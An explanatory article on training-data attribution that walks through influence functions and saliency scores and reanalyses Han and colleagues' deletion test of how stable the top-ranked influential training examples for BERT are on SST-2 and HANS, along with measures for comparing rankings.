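# Stability of Influential Training Examples When Tokens Are Deleted from the Test Input

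## What are influence scores and saliency scores?

Training-data attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by pointing to examples it learned from. The user picks one text to explain the model's prediction for, called the test input. The method then gives every training example an influence score, a number representing that example's effect on the model's output for the test input. The examples with the highest scores are the explanation. If a classifier labels a film review positive, the user gets a few training reviews that pushed it towards that label. Engineers use these lists to find mislabelled data and superficial patterns that a model depends on, and researchers have since applied the methods to large language models.

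Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, introduced the deletion test, a simple way to check how much the list of top-ranked training examples changes after a small edit to the test input. They deleted one token (a word or a piece of a word), recomputed every influence score, and counted how many of the top-ranked examples were still at the top. They picked the token by its saliency score, which measures how much each token of the input contributes to the prediction. Their model was BERT-Base, a 12-layer language encoder with about 110 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. They mainly wanted to know whether influence scores and saliency scores agree as explanations, and the stability figures come from that comparison.

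Both scores are derivatives of the same loss. Influence is about changes to the model's parameters, saliency about changes to the input. A five-word review is enough to show how each works: *a slow but moving film*. Suppose the classifier labels it positive with probability 0.90. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.105. (All numbers for this review are hypothetical.)

### The influence score

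Suppose the training set contains another review, *a deeply moving portrait*, with the label "positive". The most direct way to measure how much it affects the prediction is to remove it, retrain the model, and see how the 0.90 changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining. It needs a full training run for every training example, which would mean 10,000 runs for a training set as large as the one Han and colleagues used. Influence functions replace the retraining with a derivative. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

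Write $L(z_i,\theta)$ for the loss on training example $z_i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise the average loss over all $n$ examples. Now give $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon_i$. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. The extra weight adds a pull of $\epsilon_i\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$, and the minimum shifts until the curvature of the loss balances that pull. The rate of the shift is

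$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta), \qquad H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(z_j,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule carries the shift over to the test input, and Han and colleagues define the influence score of $z_i$ as

$$-\frac{dL_{\hat y}}{d\epsilon_i} = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

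Here $L_{\hat y}$ is the loss on the test input, measured against the label the model predicted. If the model misclassifies a review, the score is therefore based on the wrong label it predicted rather than the correct one.

The left factor, $\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}$, is the direction in parameter space along which the test loss rises fastest. Only this factor contains the test input, so only it changes when a token is deleted. The right factor is the corresponding gradient for the training example. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one text also lowers it on the other, as one would hope for two positive reviews built around *moving*. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ between them shrinks the contribution of directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because the rest of the training data constrains the parameters there, and magnifies that of directions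 in which the loss is nearly flat.

Logistic regression makes this concrete, because there the gradients have a simple form. With labels $y=\pm1$ and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the formula that Koh and Liang derive becomes, in the sign convention used above,

$$y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;\cdot\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\;\cdot\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x .$$

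$\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label on the training example. It is close to zero for examples that the model fits well, so high-influence examples are disproportionately ones it fits badly. Koh and Liang also left out $H^{-1}$ when telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then looked helpful, and every image with the other label looked harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

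A positive score means that the training example supports the prediction. Giving it extra weight lowers the loss, and removing it should make the model less confident. Removing an example is the same as setting $\epsilon_i=-1/n$, so the score divided by $n$ estimates the rise in test loss under leave-one-out retraining. If *a deeply moving portrait* has a score of 50 in a training set of 10,000, the estimated rise is 0.005, and the probability of "positive" would fall from 0.900 to about 0.896. Removing a single example rarely changes a prediction much, even if the example ranks near the top. Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign, which matters when comparing papers.

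Han and colleagues also z-normalise the scores by subtracting the training-set mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This does not change the ranking, but a normalised score of zero means average influence, which is not necessarily zero influence.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

The derivation assumes a loss surface shaped like a bowl, with the parameters sitting at the bottom. BERT satisfies neither condition.

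The loss of a deep network is not convex. Its Hessian can have negative eigenvalues (directions in which the loss curves downwards) or zero eigenvalues, in which case it has no inverse. The loss also has many minima, so retraining can end at parameters quite different from those the formula predicts. And training usually stops before it reaches a minimum; Han and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes over the data). Some of the change from retraining would then come just from training for longer. Koh and Liang show that close to a minimum this adds the same term for every training example, which leaves the ranking unchanged. How close a fine-tuned BERT must be for this to hold is an empirical question.

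The standard repair for the Hessian is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$. The inverse then has weight $1/(\mu+\lambda)$ instead of $1/\mu$ along a direction with curvature $\mu$. If $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the most negative eigenvalue, every weight is positive. The nearly flat directions also lose their enormous weights. But damping changes the quantity being estimated. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that it amounts to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ on moving the parameters. The damped score estimates the effect of removing the example and letting the trained model adjust a little, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch without it.

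Size is the other obstacle. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and nobody can store that for BERT, let alone invert it. Fortunately the score only needs the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}$, once per test input, followed by a dot product with each training gradient. LiSSA (the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) estimates this product from a power series, $H^{-1}v = v + (I-H)v + (I-H)^2v + \dots$, by repeating the step

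$$r_j = v + (I-\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0=v .$$

$\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on a few randomly drawn training examples, and software can multiply it by a vector without writing out the matrix. The series converges if the eigenvalues of $H$ are above 0 and at most 1, so users scale the loss down first. It converges most slowly in directions where the loss is flat, and damping speeds up convergence there.

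Han and colleagues used 2,500 steps with eight examples each, a scaling factor of 10,000 and a damping term of 0.003. They chose the damping value so that the recursion would converge in reasonable time, which doesn't show that 0.003 gives the right ranking. They checked convergence for every test input but ran the recursion only once per input. Koh and Liang found on handwritten digits that a single run was noisier than an average of ten but still picked out the most influential points. Even with a single run, scoring 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics card. Because LiSSA samples at random, two estimates for the same unchanged input can differ.

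Does the result still resemble leave-one-out retraining? For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found a close match. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86 on the 100 most influential points. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters, not from a random start. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates match retraining from scratch poorly in neural networks, and split the gap into five parts:

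- the difference between retraining from the current parameters and from a random start
- the penalty that damping introduces
- the effect of stopping training early
- the error from using a straight-line approximation
- the error in solving for the inverse Hessian

They attribute most of it to the first three, and conclude that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This function measures the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to where they are. The problem persists in newer models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list the same violated assumptions for language models, and add that the results of leave-one-out retraining also depend on randomness in training.

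Han and colleagues ran their own sanity check on BERT. For each test input, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence, retrained with five random seeds, and measured the model's confidence in its original prediction. On film reviews, confidence fell by an average of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 after removing a random 10%. On their other task, sentence-pair inference, it fell by 11.6 points, compared with essentially no change after random removal. So the scores do carry information about what the model learned from. But 10% of this training set is 1,000 examples, and the check does not show that the top ten, which a reader of the explanation would see, are in the right order.

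### The saliency score

Saliency scores leave the training data out of it. A language model turns each token $t$ into a vector of numbers, its embedding $e(t)$, and one can ask how the loss responds when that vector changes. Han and colleagues use the "gradient times input" version:

$$s(t) = -\nabla_{e(t)}L_{\hat y}\cdot e(t).$$

The minus sign and the multiplication by $e(t)$ look arbitrary, but they have a simple meaning. Suppose one replaced the embedding with a vector of zeros. That is a step of $-e(t)$, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss as

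$$L_{\hat y}(0)\approx L_{\hat y}(e(t)) + \nabla_{e(t)}L_{\hat y}\cdot\big(0-e(t)\big) = L_{\hat y}(e(t)) + s(t).$$

A token's saliency score is the estimated rise in loss from blanking out the token. A positive score means the token supports the prediction and the model should be less confident without it, while a negative score means the token is evidence against the prediction and blanking it out should raise the model's confidence. Many saliency methods take the absolute value and lose this distinction. Han and colleagues keep the sign, then rescale the scores so that their absolute values add up to 1 across the input.

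For *a slow but moving film*, the rescaled scores might be:

| Token | Saliency |
|---|---|
| moving | +0.50 |
| but | +0.12 |
| film | +0.05 |
| a | −0.03 |
| slow | −0.30 |

The most positive token is *moving*, the most negative is *slow*, and the median is *film*. Han and colleagues deleted these three kinds of token, one at a time.

Saliency should give only a rough estimate of how deleting a word changes the prediction. It extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change to a large one, and BERT is far from linear. It also estimates the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros, which leaves an empty slot in the sentence, whereas deletion closes the gap and moves the later words up.

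The median token can serve as a control, although Han and colleagues do not describe it as one. Deleting any token shortens the input, shifts positions and may leave the sentence ungrammatical, and these changes alone might alter some of the top training examples. The median token, *film*, has a small saliency, so deleting it has a small estimated effect on the loss. If deleting *moving* disturbs the ranking much more than deleting *film*, the extra disturbance is plausibly related to the evidence that *moving* carried.

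Deleting the median token is an imperfect control. The median score may not be the one closest to zero. In the table, *a* is closer to zero than the median token, *film*. In a review where nearly every word is positive, the median token would be positive too, and even the "most negative" token might have a score above zero. Median tokens may also include more articles and prepositions than the extremes do, and deleting an article damages a sentence less than deleting its main adjective.

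### Other ways to score training examples

Later experiments on stability use several attribution methods, most of them variations on the same formula. The simplest methods leave out the Hessian. The gradient dot product multiplies the test gradient by the training gradient, and gradient cosine also divides by the lengths of both, so an example cannot rank high just because its gradient is large.

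Relative influence, or RelatIF, keeps the Hessian but divides each influence score by a measure of how much the training example changes the model as a whole. The divisor in *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) is either the length of the parameter shift, $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)\rVert$, or the square root of the example's influence on itself. Barshan et al. object that plain influence tends to return outliers and mislabelled examples, and often the same few for many different test inputs.

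TracIn measures influence throughout training instead of analysing only the final model. Each time the optimiser takes a step on a training example, the test loss changes by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the training and test loss gradients. TracIn sums these changes, in practice over a few saved checkpoints. Representer point selection writes the model's output for the test input as a weighted sum over training examples. Each term combines the similarity of the two inputs in the last layer with how sensitive the training example's loss is to the model's output for that example. Nearest-neighbour search, a cruder method, ranks training examples by how close their internal representations are to that of the test input, and ignores labels and loss.

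For large language models, most of the effort has gone into reducing the computation the Hessian requires. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, then corrects the eigenvalues. In the paper's tests, it was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. TRAK approximates the network by a linear model and compresses the gradients with a random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that these approximations can make TRAK's exact ranking quite different from the true influence ranking, although TRAK still separates highly influential examples from unimportant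 ones. TrackStar also compresses the gradients. It corrects them with a matrix of their average products and scales each to unit length, so it compares only their directions, as gradient cosine does.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging EK-FAC and TracIn scores over up to 30 training runs rather than relying on a single trained model.

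### The three datasets

Han and colleagues worked with two tasks, and chose them because one seems to depend on individual words and the other does not.

For the word-driven task, they used SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in which sentences and phrases from film reviews are labeled positive or negative. They trained BERT on 10,000 of them, updating only the last four of its twelve layers and the output layer. The model classified 89.6% of the 872 development sentences correctly, and they randomly chose 50 of those 872 as test inputs.

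The other task is natural language inference, which is deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The training data came from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI), which has 393,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English, each labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. Han and colleagues merged the last two labels into "non-entailment" and trained a model on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs. The model reached 84.6% accuracy on the development set.

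Han and colleagues took their 30 inference test inputs from HANS rather than MNLI. HANS is a diagnostic set of 30,000 pairs in 30 sub-categories, designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will be wrong about half the time. For example, the premise *The manager was encouraged by the secretary* entails the hypothesis *The secretary encouraged the manager*. If the two nouns in the hypothesis are swapped, the words stay the same but the premise no longer entails it. The answer depends on word order and the passive construction, not on any single token. Han and colleagues therefore suspected that a score for each separate token would explain much less here than it does for film reviews.

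## What did the original deletion test find?

Deleting one word from a film review replaced between 1.6 and 3.5 of the ten top-ranked training examples on average, depending on the word. For sentence pairs, the number ranged from 2 to almost 7. Han and colleagues expected the ranking to change most when they deleted the word that most supported the prediction, and for film reviews it did. For sentence pairs, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the ranking more.

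### The procedure

Fine-tuning updates only BERT's last four layers and the output layer, so the influence scores cover about 29 million of its 110 million parameters. The ranking includes only the 10,000 fine-tuning examples, not BERT's pretraining text.

The 30 sentence pairs, one from each HANS sub-category, use a small set of nouns and verbs, so they look much alike. *The managers saw the secretaries* is a typical sentence. Some pairs are very short. One has the premise *Important athletes arrived* and the hypothesis *Athletes arrived*, so deleting one of its five words is a large change.

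The paper describes the test in a few sentences. It does not specify whether "top" examples are those with the highest positive scores or the largest absolute ones, whether BERT's special tokens could be deleted, or which label the loss uses if the deletion changes the prediction. The code that Han and colleagues released with the paper, *Influence function analysis*, answers all of these. It works as follows:

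1. The model classifies the unedited input. The code computes a saliency score for every token and an influence score for all 10,000 training examples.
2. The code sorts the tokens by signed saliency and picks the lowest, the middle and the highest. It skips the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each sentence, along with any word piece that continues a word.
3. It removes one of the chosen tokens and runs the classifier again.
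4. It recomputes all 10,000 influence scores, using the loss for whichever label the model now predicts.
5. It ranks the training examples by signed influence score and counts how many of the original top 10, 20, 50 or 100 are still in the new one.

The overlap rates in the paper are averages of these counts over all test inputs for a task. The ranking uses signed scores, so the top-k set contains the examples that most support the prediction, and the overlap rates do not measure changes among the examples that most oppose it.

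In step 3, the code "removes" a token by leaving it in place and switching off attention to it, so that no information from it reaches the other tokens. The prediction comes out as if the word were absent, except that later words keep their original positions. The results therefore don't reflect the shift in position that cutting a word out would cause, and the edit is somewhat closer to the blanking-out that saliency scores estimate. The code can also hide only part of a word. BERT splits *tedious* into *ted* and *ious*, and the code may hide *ted* and leave *ious* visible.

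The code also resets the random seed to the same value before each computation. LiSSA should then draw the same training examples in the same order for the original and edited inputs, so the two rankings largely share its sampling noise. This is good experimental practice because the overlap rate then mostly reflects the deletion. But someone who ran the method twice with different seeds might see further changes beyond those in the tables.

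The damping value of 0.003 is easy to misread. Each LiSSA step in the code is

$$r_j = v + (1-\delta)\,r_{j-1} - \frac{1}{s}\tilde H_j\, r_{j-1},$$

with $\delta = 0.003$ and $s = 10{,}000$, and the code divides the final result by $s$. Once the recursion settles, $r_j$ and $r_{j-1}$ are equal on average, which gives

$$\frac{r}{s} = (H + s\delta I)^{-1}v .$$

So the number added to the Hessian's eigenvalues is $s\delta = 30$, not 0.003. Directions with curvature far below 30 all get nearly the same weight, which moves the ranking towards the one from a plain gradient dot product. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the fine-tuned BERT, which Han and colleagues do not report.

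The test used few inputs because each ranking takes about ten minutes to compute. The released script hides five tokens per input, the three in the paper and two more. With the original ranking, that makes six rankings per input, so 80 inputs require 480 rankings, or roughly 80 hours.

### Film reviews

Han and colleagues expected that deleting the most positive token would change the ranking the most, because the model would lose confidence and might choose the other label.

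| Deleted token | Top 10 (0.1%) | Top 20 (0.2%) | Top 50 (0.5%) | Top 100 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| Median | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

The results fit the expectation at every list length. Of the ten examples shown to a reader of the explanation, about 6.5 remain after deleting the most positive token, 7.6 after deleting the most negative and 8.4 after deleting the median. Longer lists are a little more stable, but even in the top 100, deleting the most positive token replaces 28 examples.

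The stored outputs of *Influence function analysis* include two sentiment results that are not in the paper. Hiding the token whose saliency is closest to zero leaves 84.4% of the top ten training examples in place. This is almost exactly the figure for the median token, which suggests that the median token was a fair control for film reviews. Hiding a randomly chosen token leaves 79.0% in place, so about two examples in ten are replaced. That is probably the most useful figure for estimating how an arbitrary one-word edit changes a sentiment explanation.

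Outcomes for individual reviews can vary widely around these averages. The code's notebook works through one case, the negative review *a sometimes tedious film*. The first half of *tedious* has a saliency of −0.45, and *sometimes* has +0.20, the highest of any token that the code may hide. Before *sometimes* is hidden, all ten top-ranked training examples have the label "positive", including *an admittedly middling film* and *a wacky, screwball comedy*. Afterward, all ten are negative, including *tedious norwegian offering which somehow snagged an oscar nomination*.

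Deleting *sometimes* almost certainly flipped the model's prediction, although the notebook does not print the predicted labels. *Tedious* counted heavily against the original prediction, so the model had probably misclassified the review as positive and switched to "negative" after the deletion. The highest influence score also fell from 32 to 0.03, as expected if the model predicted the new label with near certainty, because the gradient of the loss would then be close to zero.

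The paper does not report how many predictions flipped. The code computes the new label after each deletion but does not save it, so counting the flips would require running the model again. The count greatly affects how to interpret the 65.2%. Suppose that 11 of the 50 predictions flipped and those reviews lost all ten examples, while the other 39 reviews kept 84.2% of theirs, the average after deleting the median token. The overall average would be 65.7%, so flips could account for the whole difference between deleting the most positive token and deleting the median one. In that case, the ranking would be fairly stable as long as the prediction stayed the same, and a complete change after a flip would hardly be a fault, because the method would then be explaining a different label. It is equally possible that few predictions flipped and many rankings changed moderately.

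### Sentence pairs

The results for natural language inference look quite different.

| Deleted token | Top 10 (0.1%) | Top 20 (0.2%) | Top 50 (0.5%) | Top 100 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 46.0% | 48.3% | 49.9% | 54.9% |
| Median | 79.3% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 33.0% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 40.9% |

Deleting the median token changes which training examples rank as most influential only slightly more than it does in film reviews, but deleting a token at either extreme changes them far more. When the most positive token is deleted, 4.6 of the ten most influential examples remain in the top ten. Only 3.3 remain when the most negative token is deleted, and 59 of the top 100 are new.

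Han and colleagues expected the reverse. Removing evidence against a prediction should strengthen the prediction and leave the label unchanged, yet it changes the ranking of training examples more than removing evidence in favour does. Label flips are also a less plausible explanation here than for film reviews, at least if the saliency scores have the right sign. The signs may be wrong, since saliency is only a rough estimate.

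The notebook again shows one case in detail, with the premise *The athlete by the doctors encouraged the senator* and the hypothesis *The athlete encouraged the senator*. The most positive token is *encouraged* in the hypothesis, with a saliency of +0.09. Hiding it leaves eight of the top ten training examples in the top ten, and the first two keep their order. The scores roughly triple, with the highest rising from 5.7 to 18.8. Influence scores can therefore change a lot while the ranking changes little, because multiplying every score by the same factor preserves their order.

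The saliency scores for this pair also show that the labels "most positive" and "median" can be misleading. Of the 15 tokens that the code may hide, 13 have negative scores. The most negative is *senator* in the hypothesis, at −0.18, twice as far from zero as the most positive token. The median token is *athlete* in the hypothesis, at −0.05. It is a poor control, because hiding it removes the subject of the sentence the model is supposed to judge. If many HANS pairs look like this one, the 79.3% for median tokens does not measure the effect of deleting an unimportant word. Inference results for near-zero tokens could settle this, but the stored outputs don't include any.

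The 79.3% should also be read with caution because some training examples evidently rank high for several HANS pairs, so a high overlap after a deletion may partly reflect a list that changes little from one input to the next. Han and colleagues print the four most supportive training examples for another HANS pair, the one about the manager and the secretary, and all four are also in the top ten for the pair about the athlete and the senator. One of them, *because you're having fun* paired with itself, has nothing to do with either topic. This overlap also makes the 33.0% look more dramatic, since these two different pairs share at least four of their top ten, whereas hiding the most negative token leaves an average of 3.3. However, one comparison is too little to establish a baseline.

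The paper gives no error bars for either table. The inference notebook plots 68% intervals around the averages for the top ten but does not print their values. The paper describes the 10,000 inference training pairs and the 50 test reviews as random samples, but the scripts take the first 10,000 pairs and items 1 to 50 from their files. These would still be random samples if the files had been shuffled beforehand.

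### Do influential examples contain the salient words?

Han and colleagues compared saliency with influence in two experiments, the second of which was the deletion test. The first involved no editing. If the word *moving* makes a model label a review positive, one might expect positive training reviews containing *moving* to have high influence scores.

To check this, they again took the most positive, most negative and median token of each test input. For each token, they averaged the influence scores of the training examples that contain it. They used only training examples whose label matched the prediction, because the effect of a word in an example with the opposite label is indirect. They repeated the calculation for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of training examples and for all of them, since influence estimates become less accurate further down the ranking.

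For film reviews, training examples containing the most positive token generally had higher influence than those containing the other tokens, but for the sentence pairs used in inference, they generally had lower influence. The two experiments agree on each task, so the odd result for inference is less likely to come from a quirk of hiding tokens.

Still, the two experiments are not fully independent. They use the same models, test inputs, saliency scores and original influence scores, so a problem with any of these would affect both. Matching words is also a crude measure for sentence pairs. HANS sentences often mention senators, bankers and athletes, who may rarely appear in a sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs. A training pair could also be influential because its hypothesis repeats the words of its premise, as in the *having fun* example, even if it shares no words with the test input.

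### What Han and colleagues concluded

Han and colleagues concluded that saliency maps and influential examples are consistent for sentiment analysis but disagree for inference, where they "could potentially tell very different stories". They suggest that influence functions may be better for tasks that depend on how words relate to each other, while simpler gradient scores may be enough for tasks like sentiment analysis.

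The first half of this conclusion has reasonable support. In film reviews, removing the token with the highest saliency changes the influence ranking most, and training examples containing that token tend to be influential.

The claim of disagreement assumes that, in the deletion test, the influence ranking should change most when the model loses the most confidence. Han and colleagues do not report how confidence changed after each deletion, and the code does not save it, so the published figures are compatible with two explanations. Deleting the most positive token may not have lowered the model's confidence much, in which case the saliency scores predicted the model's behaviour poorly. Or confidence may have fallen as expected, but the ranking does not change in step with it.

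In both tasks, deleting a token from either end of the saliency scale disturbs the ranking more than deleting the median one, and the effect is larger in inference than in film reviews. Saliency can therefore identify tokens that matter to the ranking in both tasks if its sign is ignored, but in inference the sign does not behave as expected. In the athlete pair, the most negative score was twice the size of the most positive. If that is typical of HANS, deleting the most negative token may change the ranking more because that token has a larger effect on the model. This is a guess, since the paper does not report the average size of the scores.

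The deletion test also can't show whether to trust influence functions or saliency maps when they disagree. Han and colleagues have separate evidence that influence scores carry real information, from removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. But they prefer influence functions for inference tasks mostly because of what each method can express. A saliency map scores each word separately, so it can't represent that a hypothesis reverses the order of the nouns in its premise. Influential training examples can hint at such patterns. For the pair about the manager and the secretary, the top examples all share words between premise and hypothesis, and some also reverse the order of phrases. That suggests the model was relying on shared words instead of working out the passive construction. Han and colleagues add that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model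 uses this shortcut.

The difference between the tasks may also have less to do with reasoning than Han and colleagues suppose. The film reviews came from the same source as the training data, but the HANS pairs did not, and they look little like MNLI's natural sentences. A model's gradients may well be less stable on unfamiliar inputs, whatever the task. Running the deletion test on ordinary MNLI pairs would separate the two explanations. Han and colleagues computed influence scores for 50 such pairs in an experiment on word overlap, but report no deletion results for them.

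### Newer models

All these numbers come from one small model per task. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentages from a language model with billions of parameters, which outputs a passage of text and has at least millions of candidate training examples.

Some research on larger models has tested attribution in other ways. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) evaluated influence functions on several tasks and released their code under a name that refers to the method's failures. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with statistics estimated by sampling parameters around the trained model. They judge the method by how well it predicts the results of retraining. A method could predict these results accurately for two prompts that differ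 by one word and still return different top tens for them, particularly if many training examples have almost the same score.

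## How should an overlap rate be measured and read?

Let $A$ be the top-k set for the original test input and $B$ the top-k set after the deletion. The overlap rate is

$$o=\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}.$$

With $k=10$, the overlap rate for a single test input must be a multiple of 10%. It depends only on which training examples enter or leave the top ten. An example that drops from 10th place to 11th therefore lowers the rate as much as one that drops from first to last, and reordering within the top ten doesn't change it.

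### Other ways to compare two rankings

Some papers report the Jaccard index instead. It divides the number of shared examples by the number of distinct examples in the two sets combined. If two sets of size $k$ share $ok$ examples, they contain $2k-ok$ distinct ones, so

$$J=\frac{o}{2-o}.$$

Deleting the most positive token from a film review leaves an overlap of 65.2%, which is equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 48%. Both figures measure the same change in the ranking, but the Jaccard index makes the change look much larger.

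The conversion is exact for one input but not for an average. Suppose half the inputs keep all ten examples and the other half keep none. The average overlap and the average Jaccard index are both 50%, but the formula gives 33%. For an average overlap of 65.2%, the formula gives 48%, which is the lowest possible average Jaccard index.

Converting a Jaccard index to a count of shared examples is often useful. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares influence rankings from two versions of an evaluation set and reports a Jaccard index of 0.667 for the top 50, so the two lists shared 40 examples. The rankings covered only 200 training examples, though, so two random sets of 50 would share a quarter of their members on average.

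According to *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), the Jaccard index of two top-$k$ lists is at least $(k-p)/(k+p)$ when at most $p$ swaps turn one ranking into the other. Three swaps can reduce the index for a top ten to 54% if each one exchanges an example inside the top ten for one outside it. Even thousands of swaps among examples ranked below the top ten would leave the index at 100%.

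Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If training example $i$ moves by $d_i$ places, the correlation over $n$ examples is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. With 10,000 training examples, almost all of the result comes from examples that nobody will look at. If a deletion swaps the top ten with ranks 11 to 20, the overlap rate is 0%, but Spearman's correlation is 0.99999999. If the deletion instead keeps the top ten in place and shuffles the other 9,990 at random, the overlap rate is 100% and the correlation is about 0.003.

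*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) raises the same objection to Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, and recommends rank-biased overlap instead. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced this measure for lists such as search results, which are often incomplete and matter most at the top. It computes the overlap rate $A_d$ at every depth $d$ and takes a weighted average:

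$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d .$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall. With $p=0.8$, the overlap at depth 1 gets 20% of the weight, the overlap at depth 2 gets 16%, and so on.

Ten hypothetical training examples, A to J, show how far the measures can disagree. The original ranking is alphabetical and the explanation consists of the top three. (Both lists contain the same ten examples, so the calculation sets $A_d$ to 1 from depth ten onwards.)

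| New ranking | Change | Overlap, k = 3 | Jaccard | Spearman | RBO, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B D C E F G H I J | 3rd and 4th trade places | 67% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| B C D E F G H I J A | 1st falls to last | 67% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| D E F A B C G H I J | top three trade with next three | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| A B C J I H G F E D | bottom seven reverse | 100% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.87 |

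The overlap rate is the same whether the weakest of the three examples narrowly drops out or the strongest falls to the bottom. Spearman's correlation is lowest in the last row, where the explanation has not changed. Rank-biased overlap handles these cases best, but a value of 0.61 has no plain meaning and depends on the choice of $p$. An overlap rate measures how many of the listed examples remain, so it is a sensible headline figure if reported with a second measure. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) reported both the top-k intersection and Spearman's correlation in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, where they altered images to change their influence rankings.

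### List length and near-duplicates

Overlap usually rises with $k$, because an example in fifth place must drop much further to leave the top 100 than to leave the top ten. It necessarily reaches 100% when $k$ equals the size of the training set. In the original film-review test, the overlap after deleting the most positive token rose from 65.2% for the top ten to 72.0% for the top 100. Random agreement accounts for less than one percentage point of that rise.

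Overlap also depends on the size of the training set. If Han and colleagues had ranked all of MNLI's sentence pairs instead of a sample, many more examples would probably have scored close to the tenth-ranked one, and a smaller disturbance would have pushed it out of the top ten. A top-ten overlap from a language model with millions of candidate texts is therefore not directly comparable with the original figures.

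Near-duplicates in the training data can make an explanation look less stable than it is. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess which language a surname comes from. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the six training names that RelatIF ranks highest include both *Tzarakov* and *Tsarakov*. If an edit to the test input replaced one of these in the ranking with another spelling of the same name, the overlap rate would fall by a sixth, but a reader would learn the same thing. A larger cluster can lower the rate much more. If small fluctuations determine which 10 of 20 near-copies fill the top ten, two rankings will share only five examples on average.

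This is likely to happen in SST-2, because its training examples include phrases cut from the same sentences. Han and colleagues counted each phrase separately, so some of the "new" examples after a deletion may be fragments of old ones.

Exact duplicates can instead raise the overlap rate. Two training examples with the same text and label have the same gradient and therefore the same influence score. If the sorting program breaks ties by position in the file, it puts them in the same order before and after the deletion. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found that breaking ties by document number inflates the similarity between search rankings for this reason.

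One remedy is to group similar training examples and compare rankings of the groups. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tried this with models pretrained on synthetic tables, grouping the training tasks by the mechanism that generated them. Grouping raised the stability of influence rankings across random seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91 for one method, and by similar or smaller amounts for three others. So interchangeable examples explain some, but not most, of the instability in that setting.

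### Comparing with chance

Two random sets of $k$ examples from a training set of $n$ share a fraction $k/n$ on average. In the original test, this chance overlap ranges from 0.1% for the top ten to 1% for the top 100. Every published overlap is far above chance, including the 33.0% for inference.

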